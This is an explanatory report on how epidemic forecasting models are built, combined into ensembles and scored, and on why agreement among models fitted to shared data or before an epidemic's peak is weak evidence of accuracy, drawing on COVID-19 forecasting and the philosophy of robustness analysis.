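# What agreement among epidemic models shows about forecast accuracy

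## How epidemic models differ and how their forecasts are combined and scored

Epidemic models are equations or computer simulations that estimate how fast an infection is spreading and how many people it will reach. Health authorities use them to plan hospital beds, vaccination and restrictions. In a large outbreak, several teams usually model the same epidemic using different methods, and sometimes they arrive at nearly the same number. This report is about how much that agreement should increase confidence in the number.

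In March 2020, SPI-M-O, the group of modellers advising the UK government, compared its members' estimates informally and reported the position they could agree on. Its *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), dated 2 March, estimated that infections in Wuhan had doubled every 4 to 6 days. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) report that SAGE, the government's main scientific committee, worked with a doubling time of about 5 to 6 days. They found that confirmed cases in the UK were doubling about every 3 days. Over two weeks, 1,000 cases become about 5,800 with a doubling time of 5.5 days, and about 25,000 with one of 3 days.

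Most of the early estimates relied on the same limited data from the first weeks of the epidemic in China, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. But agreement also helped to correct the error. On 20 March, Pellis and colleagues presented their 3-day figure to the modelling group, supported by case counts from several countries and Italian hospital data. A team at Public Health England had separately reached 3 days from English cases and deaths, and SAGE quickly revised its estimate. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), from the same day, gives 3 to 5 days for cases in intensive care. The size of the original error is open to some argument, since one of the group's modellers later put the mid-March doubling time between 3.7 and 4.2 days in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

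The UK government's *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of a report on the pandemic, recommends using at least three models for a question and holds that when they give the same message "there is greater faith in the results". To judge whether that faith is justified, readers need to know something about how the models work and how forecasters score their predictions.

### Reproduction number, growth rate and doubling time

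The reproduction number is the average number of people each case infects. Its starting value, R0, applies when nobody is immune and nobody has acted to slow the spread. An epidemic grows when the reproduction number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, but the number doesn't show how fast. With an R0 of 2, cases could double every three days or every three months.

The growth rate, r, measures an epidemic's speed as the proportional daily increase in infections or cases, so over t days they multiply by e^(rt). The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r. Pellis and colleagues estimated a UK growth rate of 0.24 per day, which gives a doubling time of just under 3 days.

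Converting between the growth rate and R0 requires an assumption about how long people stay infectious and when they pass the infection on. In the simplest model, R0 = 1 + r × D, where r is the daily growth rate and D is the average infectious period in days. A growth rate of 0.24 with D = 5 gives an R0 of 2.2. A growth rate of 0.12 with D = 10 gives the same R0, but that epidemic takes twice as long to double. Pellis and colleagues show this with a published R0 of 2.2 that rested on a doubling time of 7.4 days. A shorter, earlier infectious period yields the same R0 with a doubling time of about 3.5 days. Two teams can therefore agree on R0 but differ widely on how fast the epidemic is growing.

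### The main model structures

A model's structure is what it represents (infection, immunity, behaviour, or only the curve of past counts) and how it links these together.

**Compartmental models** divide the population into groups and move people between them at set rates. The classic version has three: S, the share of people still susceptible; I, the share infectious; and R, the share removed by recovery or death (a different R from the reproduction number). Its equations are

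dS/dt = −βSI,  dI/dt = βSI − γI,  dR/dt = γI

where β is the rate at which an infectious person transmits and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover or die, so that D = 1/γ and R0 = β/γ. Infections stop growing when the susceptible share falls to 1/R0. With an R0 of 3, that means when a third of the population is still susceptible, and by the formula in Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, about 30% of everyone is then infectious at once. They also list what the model leaves out: it has no delay between catching the infection and passing it on, it lets everyone mix evenly, and immunity never fades. Larger versions add compartments for people incubating the disease, for age groups or for the vaccinated. The inputs are the rates and the starting shares, and modellers usually tune β until the model's curve matches reported cases, admissions or deaths.

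**Branching processes** model chains of infection in which each case infects a random number of others. The average of that number is the reproduction number. These models suit the first weeks of an outbreak, when chance can decide whether it dies out. They need data on the cases so far, the usual time between one infection and the next, and a rough estimate of how much the number of people each case infects varies.

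**Agent-based models** simulate individual people in households, schools and workplaces, and how infection spreads through their contacts. Modellers build them from census, contact and travel data, then calibrate them to observed cases or deaths. One example is CovidSim, from Imperial College London.

**Renewal-equation models** skip the compartments and compute today's infections from recent ones:

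I(t) = R(t) × [w(1)·I(t−1) + w(2)·I(t−2) + …]

Here I(t) is the number of new infections on day t, R(t) is the current reproduction number, and w(s) is the share of a person's onward transmission that happens s days after infection. The inputs are a daily series of counts and the weights w. To forecast, the modeller also has to make an assumption about future R(t), often that it will stay at its current value.

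**Growth-curve models** fit an S-shaped curve to the cumulative case count, C, and use no other data. The logistic curve follows dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K), where K is the final total, and the Gompertz curve follows dC/dt = rC·ln(K/C). Regardless of how the disease spreads, daily cases peak when C reaches half the final total in the logistic curve and about 37% of it in the Gompertz curve.

**Machine-learning models** learn patterns from past data, using methods that range from decision trees to the neural networks behind language models. They usually take past counts and other data, such as mobility data. *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2025) notes that deep learning often needs a lot of data, which makes it less practical early in an outbreak. Some newer hybrid models build a neural network into a compartmental model, as *How (Not) to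 Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026) describes.

Compartmental, branching and agent-based models are mechanistic, which means they simulate transmission. Renewal models are semi-mechanistic because they represent transmission only through a reproduction number. Growth curves and most machine learning models are statistical and extrapolate patterns in the data. Regardless of how well they forecast, mechanistic models have the advantage that outsiders can check their parts, such as the length of the infectious period, against other evidence.

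Despite this variety, the models mostly use the same surveillance counts. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) examined 28 models that forecast US deaths. Reported cases were an input to 24 of them, and the other four included a naive baseline and an ensemble of the other models. Only ten used hospital data, ten used demographic data and nine used mobility data. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) is an extreme case. It combines ten models, including two compartmental models, several growth curves and simple time-series methods, and calibrates them on daily incidence. If that count is wrong, for example because testing has changed, the error will affect all ten models.

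Models can share components as well as data. Imperial College's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists COVID-19 models with different structures, including CovidSim and the renewal-based EpiEstim, alongside a shared representation of disease severity and healthcare demand.

### Forecasts, scenario projections and what agreement means

A forecast gives probabilities for what will happen and can be scored once the outcome is known, whereas a scenario projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. In autumn 2020, SPI-M-O's combined projections showed that daily hospital admissions in England could match or exceed those of the spring if policy and behaviour did not change. A lockdown that prevented this would not have made the projection wrong.

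The distinction matters for agreement because modellers often give their scenarios common assumptions. The UK government chapter explains that modellers exploring the lifting of England's lockdown in 2021 chose a range of reproduction numbers, ran at least three models from each and combined the results. Models that start from the same reproduction number will tend to produce similar curves, but this is not evidence that the real reproduction number will take that value.

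In practice the two kinds overlap. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a project that collected forecasts from many teams in one format, asked for "unconditional" forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour. Cramer and colleagues report that most models instead made predictions that depended on some assumption about these changes, stated or not. Such assumptions matter more in longer-range forecasts. According to *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, forecast accuracy falls rapidly beyond about a month, partly because people change how much they mix.

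Agreement is how close the models' predictions are to one another, and spread is the measured distance between them. Accuracy is how close the predictions are to what happens. If three models predict 980, 1,000 and 1,020 hospital admissions and 2,000 people are admitted, the spread is small, but each prediction is only about half the actual number.

Models can also agree about one period or question and disagree about another. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* (James, Salomon and colleagues, 2021) describes eight tuberculosis models for South Africa, all calibrated to the same range for 2012. The models look alike around that year, but from 2000 to 2025 some show incidence rising steeply, some show it steady and some show it falling. Four malaria models in the same review largely agreed on which interventions worked best but disagreed enormously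 on how well any of them worked.

A consensus among models can mislead when they err in the same direction. A national survey in South Africa allowed a check on ten HIV models. For some outcomes, the models' estimates were scattered around the survey's value. For others, most or all of the models fell on the same side of the survey's confidence interval. Averaging the models helps when their errors are scattered, but it cannot remove an error that most of them share.

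### How an ensemble is made

An ensemble is one forecast made by combining the forecasts of several models. Each team submits a set of quantiles for each target. A 90% quantile of 150, for instance, means that the model gives a 90% chance of 150 or fewer. The organisers then take the mean or the median of the models' values at each quantile. Here is a small invented case:

| | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
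|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 100 | 130 |
| Model B | 90 | 110 | 150 |
| Model C | 150 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Mean ensemble | 107 | 203 | 427 |
| Median ensemble | 90 | 110 | 150 |

A single extreme forecast can shift an ensemble's mean a long way but has little effect on its median. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub began with the mean in March 2021 and switched to the median that July, after highly anomalous submissions had produced extremely wide uncertainty (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023, *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*). The US influenza ensemble, with about 30 contributing teams, also uses an unweighted median (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*). Organisers can instead give more weight to models with a good recent record, but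 the teaching slides in NFIDD's *Multi-model ensembles* describe this as rarely better than equal weights. The median's drawback is that when only one model detects a real change, its forecast has little effect on the ensemble.

With both methods, a reader who sees only the ensemble cannot tell whether the models agreed. If one model's 80% interval is 90 to 110 and another's is 290 to 310, the mean ensemble's interval is 190 to 210. That interval is as narrow as each model's, but it covers a range to which both models assign low probability. This happens because averaging quantiles averages the widths of the intervals and ignores the distance between the models. Other ways of pooling forecasts take that distance into account.

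These are also ensembles of opportunity, made of whichever models teams submit. The European hub let anyone contribute. Nobody chose the models as a sample of the possible ways to model an epidemic, so forecasts may cluster simply because one approach is popular.

### How forecasters keep score

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated prediction interval. A 95% interval should contain about 95% of them. Much lower coverage means the forecasts are overconfident, and higher coverage means the intervals are wider than they need to be. Coverage cannot be the only test, because very wide intervals can easily achieve it. It can also make a model look better or worse than it is when there is little independent evidence, since outcomes in fifty states during the same week of the same wave are not independent of each other.

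The interval score charges for width as well as for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The last term is zero if y is inside the interval. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance between y and the interval adds 10 points to the score.

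If a model forecasts 100 to 150 hospital admissions at the 80% level and 130 people are admitted, the forecast scores the width of its interval, 50. If 170 are admitted, the outcome is 20 above the top of the interval, and the score is 50 + 10 × 20 = 250. A more cautious forecast of 80 to 180 would score 100 in both cases, which is worse than the narrow forecast's score with 130 admissions and much better with 170. The formula doesn't take other models into account, so if five teams had all submitted 100 to 150, each would have scored 250 with 170 admissions.

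The weighted interval score (WIS) extends this to many intervals at once:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × (interval score at level α_k)] / (K + ½)

where m is the forecast's median and K is the number of intervals, 11 in the US COVID-19 hub, running from 10% to 98%. For a forecast that gives a single number and no uncertainty, it reduces to the ordinary absolute error. Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe, which is the main reason for using it, and *EpiFlow* (2026) describes it as the field's de facto standard.

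A forecast can get a better WIS for being nearer the outcome even when every forecast is too far off to be much use to a hospital. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for a week in which the count came to 190. One was centred on 60 with wide uncertainty, the other on 80 with somewhat less. A later *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the first a WIS of 105.3 and the second 88.9, where lower is better. The logarithmic score, an older measure that depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, is better for the first forecast.

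A raw WIS is in the units of the data, such as admissions or deaths, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Hubs therefore compare it with the WIS of a baseline, a naive forecast that usually assumes the latest value will persist, with uncertainty that widens over time. They report the ratio as a relative WIS, and a value below 1 means that the model beat the baseline. Sherratt and colleagues used the persistence forecast as their baseline, while *EpiFlow* used ARIMA, a standard time-series method. Because the ratio depends on the baseline, their relative scores are not directly comparable.

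## The mathematics and logic of agreement

Forecasters can measure the spread of a set of forecasts, meaning how far apart they are, as soon as teams submit them, but can measure the forecasts' error only once the outcome is known. Treating agreement as a sign of accuracy means using the spread as a guide to the error. An exact identity relates the two, but the same spread can occur with a wide range of errors.

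### The error of an average forecast

Suppose N models forecast the values f₁ to f_N, their average is f̄ and the outcome is y. Then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the models minus the variance of their forecasts around that average. Each model's error can be written as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), where fᵢ is the model's forecast, f̄ is the average forecast and y is the outcome. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero. The identity holds regardless of how the models work.

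If three models forecast 900, 1,000 and 1,100 hospital admissions and the outcome is 2,000, their squared errors are 1,210,000, 1,000,000 and 810,000, which average 1,006,667. Subtracting the variance of the forecasts, 6,667, leaves 1,000,000, the squared error of the average forecast. Averaging the forecasts therefore removes less than 1% of the average squared error.

Suppose the forecasts had instead been 500, 2,000 and 3,500. Their average squared error is 1,500,000, so the individual models did worse on average. But their variance is also 1,500,000, and the average forecast is exactly right.

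Because a variance is never negative, the average forecast's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of the models. The ensemble can still do worse than the best model, as in the first example, where the model that forecast 1,100 beat the average of the three. A similar guarantee holds for absolute errors, but averaging gives no improvement over the models' average absolute error when every model misses in the same direction. The three models missed by 1,100, 1,000 and 900, which is 1,000 on average, and their average forecast also missed by 1,000.

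An ensemble that averages quantiles also has a WIS no higher than the average WIS of its members. Median ensembles, which several hubs use, can have a higher WIS than that average. For example, if two models forecast 1,000, a third forecasts 2,000 and the outcome is 2,000, the median is off by 1,000, while the models are off by 667 on average.

The identity also makes disagreement more informative than agreement in one respect. The left-hand side can't be negative, so the models' average squared error must be at least as large as their variance. If three models forecast 100, 1,000 and 1,900, their root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is at least 735 whatever the outcome. Close agreement doesn't set an upper limit on the error. If the forecasts are 900, 1,000 and 1,100, the outcome could still be 1,000 or 20,000.

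### Correlated errors

The identity describes one set of forecasts after the outcome is known. To work out what to expect from an ensemble over many forecasts, we need some assumptions about the errors. In the simplest case, all N models are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero in the long run. Each model has the same error variance s², so s is the typical size of a model's error, and each pair of models has the same error correlation c.

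When c is between 0 and 1, each model's error behaves like the sum of two parts. One part is common to all the models and has variance cs². The other belongs to that model alone and has variance (1 − c)s². Averaging does nothing to the common part, but it divides the variance of the individual parts by N. The variance of the mean forecast's error is therefore cs² + (1 − c)s²/N, and its typical size is

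error of the mean = s·√(c + (1 − c)/N)

The spread depends only on the individual parts, because the common part moves all the forecasts up or down together. The expected variance of the forecasts around their mean (dividing by N − 1, as is usual for samples) is (1 − c)s², so

expected spread = s·√(1 − c)

With 20 models, the formulas give the following results. The last column, the effective number of models, is explained below.

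| Error correlation c | Error of the mean | Expected spread | Error ÷ spread | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22s | 1.00s | 0.22 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.79s | 0.63s | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.95s | 0.32s | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The individual models are equally accurate in all three rows. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the spread shrinks by about two-thirds and the error of the mean more than quadruples. Among these ensembles, the more tightly the forecasts cluster, the less accurate their mean is.

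Agreement is informative when it comes from a small s, meaning that each model is close to the truth. Suppose 20 forecasts of hospital admissions have a spread of 158. They could come from models that each typically miss by 500 and have an error correlation of 0.9, in which case their mean typically misses by 476. They could also come from models that each typically miss by 158 and have unrelated errors, in which case their mean typically misses by 35. The spread is the same in both cases, so only the models' past errors can distinguish them, and only if s and the error correlation c have stayed roughly the same. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) points out that correlations between models can shift over time and from one target to another.

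The effective number of models is the number with unrelated errors whose mean would be just as accurate:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

As N grows, this approaches 1/c. With a correlation of c = 0.6, an ensemble of any size is equivalent to at most 1.67 independent models, and going from 20 models to 100 only reduces the error of the mean from 0.79s to 0.78s.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since Dudley and Eisenberg found an average of about 0.60 among models in the US COVID-19 hub. They illustrate the effect of correlation with 28 unbiased models, each with an error 95% as large as the baseline's. They calculate that if the errors were unrelated, the ensemble's error would be 0.95/28, or about 3% of the baseline's. The correct figure is 18%, because averaging divides the variance by 28 but the typical error only by √28, or about 5.3. With a correlation of 0.6, the ensemble's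 error is 74% of the baseline's, so they are still right that correlation reduces the benefit of averaging.

The formula's result is also close to the hub's record. The median model's error was 87% of the baseline's, and the ensemble's was 66%. For 28 models with errors of 87% and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives an ensemble error of 68%. Some of that match is luck, since the correlation comes from case forecasts and the errors from death forecasts.

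In real ensembles, the correlation varies between pairs of models. The models tend to fall into families of similar ones, and equal weights then favour the largest family. Suppose 18 of 20 models are near-copies of one another and the other two are near-copies of a different model, with unrelated errors between the families. A reader who counted forecasts would see 18 out of 20 in agreement. The plain average has a typical error of 0.91s. Averaging within each family first and then across the two reduces it to 0.71s, which is why Dudley and Eisenberg suggest grouping similar models before combining them.

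For the same reason, adding a less accurate model can improve an ensemble more than adding a more accurate one. If a model typically misses by 100, averaging it with an equally accurate model whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with its own reduces the typical error to 97. Averaging it with a model that typically misses by 130 but has unrelated errors reduces it to 82. The forecasts typically differ by 45 in the first pair and by 164 in the second, so the pair that disagrees more produces the more accurate average.

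So far the models have been unbiased. If they all share a bias b, then

error of the mean = √(b² + s²·(c + (1 − c)/N))

and the expected spread doesn't change at all. With 20 models, s = 100, c = 0 and a shared bias of 500, the mean typically misses by about 500, while the forecasts have a spread of 100. More models of the same kind won't help. In a single forecast, nobody can tell a shared bias from a shared random error. Over many forecasts the random errors cancel out and a constant bias doesn't, so forecasters can estimate it from the record and subtract it. A bias that comes and goes is harder to remove. If laboratories suddenly test fewer people, for instance, models that estimate infections from case counts may all start to come out too low, and their past errors will give no warning.

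### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement supports a forecast only if the models would have been less likely to agree had they been wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. Let "right" mean that the models' consensus falls within some stated distance of the outcome, such as 20%. Then

P(right | agreement) = P(agreement | right) × P(right) / [P(agreement | right) × P(right) + P(agreement | wrong) × P(wrong)]

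Suppose the consensus has a 50% chance of being right before anyone checks whether the models agree, and that models agree 80% of the time when they are right. If they also agree 80% of the time when they are wrong, the probability that the consensus is right after seeing agreement is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5, which is unchanged. If they agree only 20% of the time when they are wrong, the probability rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

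In the case where agreement raises the probability to 0.8, disagreement lowers it to 0.2. Where agreement adds no information, neither does disagreement. It is therefore inconsistent to be reassured when models agree but dismiss their disagreement as noise.

Anything that pushes models towards the same answer regardless of the truth makes them more likely to agree when they are wrong. Calibration can do this. The South African tuberculosis models described earlier would have matched one another in 2012 just as well if the range they were fitted to had been wrong. Using separate data makes agreement on a wrong answer less likely. The two teams that estimated a 3-day doubling time for the UK in March 2020 used different data, so a fault in one source would not automatically have led the other team to the same wrong figure.

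Agreement among models is weaker evidence of accuracy when the models can fail for the same reason. A well-known argument by the philosopher William Wimsatt, recounted in Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), assumes that methods fail independently. If each of n methods has a probability p of misleading, the probability that all of them mislead is then pⁿ. With five models and p = 0.3, that is 0.24%. Schupbach objects that models in the same field share many possible sources of failure, so learning that one is unreliable should usually increase suspicion of the others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an input common to all five models is wrong enough to mislead every one of them, and that the remaining failures are independent. Each model can still have a 30% chance of misleading, but the chance that all five do so is slightly over 20%.

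Agreement can still be evidence when the sources aren't fully independent. Harris (2025) shows this in *Robustness Reexamined* with the example of a detective who questions a group of people about a murder. Exactly one of them saw it, and the others can only guess or lie. If they all name the same suspect without having colluded, the detective should become more confident that the suspect is guilty. If the group is one truthful witness and two people who guess at random among five equally likely suspects, the probability that a given suspect is guilty rises from 20% to 47% when one person names that suspect, to 73% when two do, and to 100% when all three do.

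In room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so the answers after the first add no information. Harris also considers a detective who doesn't know which room they are in. Someone reading an epidemic ensemble is usually in the same position.

The detective can trust the agreement in Room A because he knows there is a witness. To trust agreement among forecasts in the same way, we would need good reason to believe that at least one model is close to the truth when they all agree. A good overall record isn't enough. The range of an ensemble's forecasts might have contained the outcome in 90% of past weeks just because it was usually wide. We need to know how often the range contained the outcome in the weeks when it was narrow.

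### Robustness analysis

Biologists and philosophers have argued about agreement among models since the 1960s, mostly under the name of robustness analysis, which means checking whether different models give the same result. The ecologist Richard Levins proposed it in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) as a way of coping with models that all contain false simplifications. He recommended treating a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they lead to similar results, the result is a "robust theorem", which doesn't depend much on the details of any one model. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", where the lies are the models' false simplifications.

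One of the paper's examples is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Two models lead to this result, one with two distinct environments and one with a continuous range of environments. Both ignore genetics, so Levins adds a third, in which a single gene with two variants determines how well an organism does. This model gives the same result, as long as the environments differ enough.

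In a contrasting example, which is more useful for judging forecasts, two quite different models agreed because of an artefact they shared. The standard logistic equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, implies that populations with a higher growth rate r have a smaller average size, and another biologist had derived the same result from a system of many predators and prey with no carrying capacity K. Levins traced both results to an unintended side effect of a high r, which in these models also makes a population crash faster once it exceeds what the environment can support. Adding a term −px to the logistic equation, for deaths from outside predators, can reverse the result. With K constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

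The best-known criticism of robustness analysis came from Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. If at least one of the models is known to be true, then whatever they all imply must be true. If all the models are known to be false, their shared implication may be false too. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, agreement doesn't establish that the implication is true. Robustness analysis is sure to work only in the first case, which never applies to modellers who use it because all their models are idealised. Orzack and Sober also object that robustness analysis seems to confirm claims about the world without observing it. Models chosen because they share an assumption also can't be independent.

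Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replies that models are partly true and partly false, and that the point is to find out what follows from the true part. Let C be the shared core, V₁, V₂ and so on the varying simplifications, and R the result. If C leads to R with each V, and the Vs cover every admissible alternative, then C leads to R by itself. If the Vs cover only some alternatives, confidence that C usually leads to R should grow with the range covered. Modellers use observation both to choose the core and to test its predictions.

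This answers the charge that robustness analysis tries to do without data, but it also means that agreement can establish only that R follows if the core is right. Scenario projections built on a shared reproduction number have the same limit. Levins also asks for models that differ as widely as possible outside the core, which is hard to achieve in an ensemble of whatever models teams submit.

*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2006) makes the conditional form explicit with models of predators and prey. In the simplest model, the average number of predators divided by the average number of prey is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and the prey gain relative to their predators. Adding a limit K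 on the number of prey changes the ratio to r·(b/m − 1/(aK)), where a is the capture rate. A pesticide still lowers the ratio in this model, and also in one where predators can eat only so much. Other features of the simplest model are more fragile. For example, its populations oscillate forever, but they no longer do so when prey numbers are limited.

From cases like this, Weisberg describes a four-step procedure. The modeller finds a result shared by a varied set of models, looks for the common structure that produces it, translates both into claims about the world, and then tests which changes break the link between structure and result. This leads to a statement of the form "other things being equal, if this structure is present, this result will follow". According to Weisberg, confidence in such a statement should come from past success in describing similar systems with the same kind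 of mathematics, not from agreement among the models. Using the statement to predict something in a real system also requires showing that the structure is present and that nothing else overrides its effect.

Epidemiology has robust results of this kind. If immunity lasts and no new susceptible people arrive, each infection leaves fewer people to infect, so an epidemic will eventually peak and decline even if nobody changes their behaviour. Compartmental and agent-based models both lead to this conclusion, but it doesn't give the peak's date or height. The malaria models mentioned earlier similarly agreed far more on the ranking of interventions than on the size of their effects. Agreement on a direction or a ranking can therefore be well founded even when agreement on a number would not be.

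One part of Weisberg's account is hard to apply to epidemic forecasts. Weisberg holds that if a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon all share a structure, the real system very probably has that structure too. But modellers may share an assumption because it is convenient, because they trained in the same tradition or because the available data support nothing more detailed. In that case, the assumption's popularity is weak evidence about the epidemic.

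Climate science is the closest parallel to epidemic ensembles, since it also uses many models from separate groups to make numerical projections. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asks under what conditions agreement would make a hypothesis about future climate likely to be true, justify significantly more confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure. Parker concludes that, on the arguments the paper considers, the climate models of the time don't meet those conditions.

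Two replies to this argument give little more reason to trust a number because models agree on it. Elisabeth Lloyd, whose argument Schupbach summarises, points to 14 climate models that all include rising greenhouse gas concentrations as a key cause of warming. Lloyd takes their agreement as support for that shared causal claim, not for any particular projection. Dethier accepts that agreement is a poor measure but doesn't blame the models, and expects other ways of using them to be more informative. That distinction also applies to epidemic models, because a hub's past errors and coverage contain information that a simple count of agreeing models omits.

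Schupbach tries to defend robustness without requiring independence at all. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in water, which the botanist Robert Brown observed in pollen in 1827. One early explanation was that pollen had an inherent sexual drive. Brown ruled this out when he saw the same motion in powdered minerals. The two experiments were far from independent, since they shared almost everything except the particles, but the second was valuable because the sexual-drive explanation implied that minerals would not move this way. On this view, another model adds support when it removes an assumption that might have produced the result. If critics suspect that a forecast depends on assuming that everyone mixes evenly, a model with households and schools is a useful check, even if it is otherwise identical.

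Harris objects that this works for experiments but not for a large class of models. Brownian motion happens in the world, and molecular collisions explain it. But when several epidemic models show an intervention eradicating a disease, the result exists only in the models. Even if the intervention will work, that doesn't by itself explain why the models show it working. The explanation must also include the claim that the models are adequate for the question, and not by luck. But the models often make incompatible assumptions. If those differences matter, at most one model can be adequate, so the explanation can't be true. If they don't matter, the models were bound to agree, and no rival explanation predicts that they would differ.

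Harris argues, less convincingly, that a modeller who doesn't know whether the differences matter is no better off. Such a modeller thinks the result might depend on a particular assumption, and finding the same result without that assumption is evidence that it doesn't. This finding doesn't settle how much confidence in the forecast should rise, because it also makes it more likely that the models were bound to agree.

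McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that what a set of assumptions implies is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know it and would learn nothing from seeing several models produce the same result. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, forthcoming in the *European Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, that real modellers aren't perfect reasoners and often don't know which of their assumptions a result depends on. When the result still holds without an assumption they had thought necessary, they have reason to believe that the assumptions the models share produce it. They learn almost nothing if they vary only the assumptions they already expected not to affect the result.

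Lehtinen nevertheless concedes part of the original objection. Finding that a result is robust doesn't change how strongly any direct observation supports it. Robustness can connect the result more firmly to the core assumptions, but the evidence for those assumptions has to come from data. For an epidemic forecast, the data could come from surveys of how much people are mixing or blood tests for existing immunity.

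## Why models fitted before the peak tend to fail together

Before an epidemic peaks, case counts contain a lot of information about how fast it is growing but very little about when growth will stop. Modellers have to make assumptions about when growth will stop, whatever the structure of their models. If they make similar assumptions, their forecasts will agree even if the assumptions are wrong.

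### Two epidemics that start alike

In the SIR model described earlier, a transmission rate β of 0.3 per day and a recovery rate γ of 0.2 per day give an R0 of 1.5. Suppose two epidemics have these rates and differ only in their effective population, the number of people the infection can reach. It is 1,000,000 in one epidemic and 100,000 in the other, perhaps because the second infection stays within a few communities.

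The growth rate at any moment is βS − γ, where S is the share of the effective population still susceptible. The share eventually infected, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0·z), which gives 58.3% in both epidemics.

| | Effective population 1,000,000 | Effective population 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time after 1,000 infections | 6.95 days | 7.15 days |
| Doubling time after 10,000 infections | 7.15 days | 9.90 days |
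| Doubling time after 33,300 infections | 7.70 days | growth has stopped |
| Most people infectious at once | 63,000 | 6,300 |
| Final number of infections | 583,000 | 58,300 |

After 1,000 infections, the larger epidemic is producing about 100 new infections a day and the smaller one about 98. A daily count of 100 typically varies by about 10 by chance, so nobody could tell the two apart yet. The difference becomes obvious only as the smaller epidemic approaches its peak. If both start from the same number of infections, the larger one peaks about 23 days later, which is how long an epidemic takes to grow tenfold at this rate.

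A compartmental model and an agent-based model that assume a million people are at risk could both project a total of roughly 583,000 infections. If the infection can reach only 100,000 people, both totals will be ten times too high.

Early data don't determine R0 either, because it also depends on how long people stay infectious. The rates above give an initial growth rate (β − γ) of 0.1, but so do β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, which give an R0 of 2 and a final size of 80%. Rates of β = 0.15 and γ = 0.05 also give the same initial growth, but R0 is then 3 and the final size is 94%.

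Incomplete reporting adds a problem that more case data can't solve. An epidemic among 100,000 people with every infection reported has the same curve of reported cases, from start to finish, as one among 1,000,000 people with one infection in ten reported, if both begin with the same share of people infected.

### What can be estimated, and when

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would allow only one value for it. It is practically identifiable if the noisy, incomplete data that modellers have can narrow it to a small range. When the reporting rate is known, β and γ in the SIR model are structurally identifiable, but before the peak they are often not practically identifiable.

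In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic in a population of 10 million with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, so the true R0 was 3. They added random noise to the daily infections 1,000 times and fitted the model to each version, using data up to about the peak on day 120. The estimates of β and γ fell almost exactly along a line on which β − γ was constant. The fits therefore determined the growth rate well, but their estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01.

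The noise in this experiment was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 infections a day, more than the true daily count for roughly the first 80 days. Conditions were otherwise favorable, because the researchers fitted the correct model, knew how the epidemic had started and worked with data in which every infection was reported. They also derived the reason for the pattern. For about the first 80% of the time to the peak, raising or lowering β and γ together by the same amount changes the epidemic's course less than any other change of the same size to the two parameters.

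The same researchers then fitted the model to New York City's reported COVID-19 cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020, assuming that 5% of infections were reported. The best fit had β = 4.82 and γ = 4.22, which implies that people stay infectious for less than six hours. Its R0 was only 1.14, yet its growth rate was 0.6 per day, so infections doubled every 1.2 days. Testing was expanding quickly at the time, but because the reporting rate was fixed at 5%, the fit counted the extra cases as extra infections.

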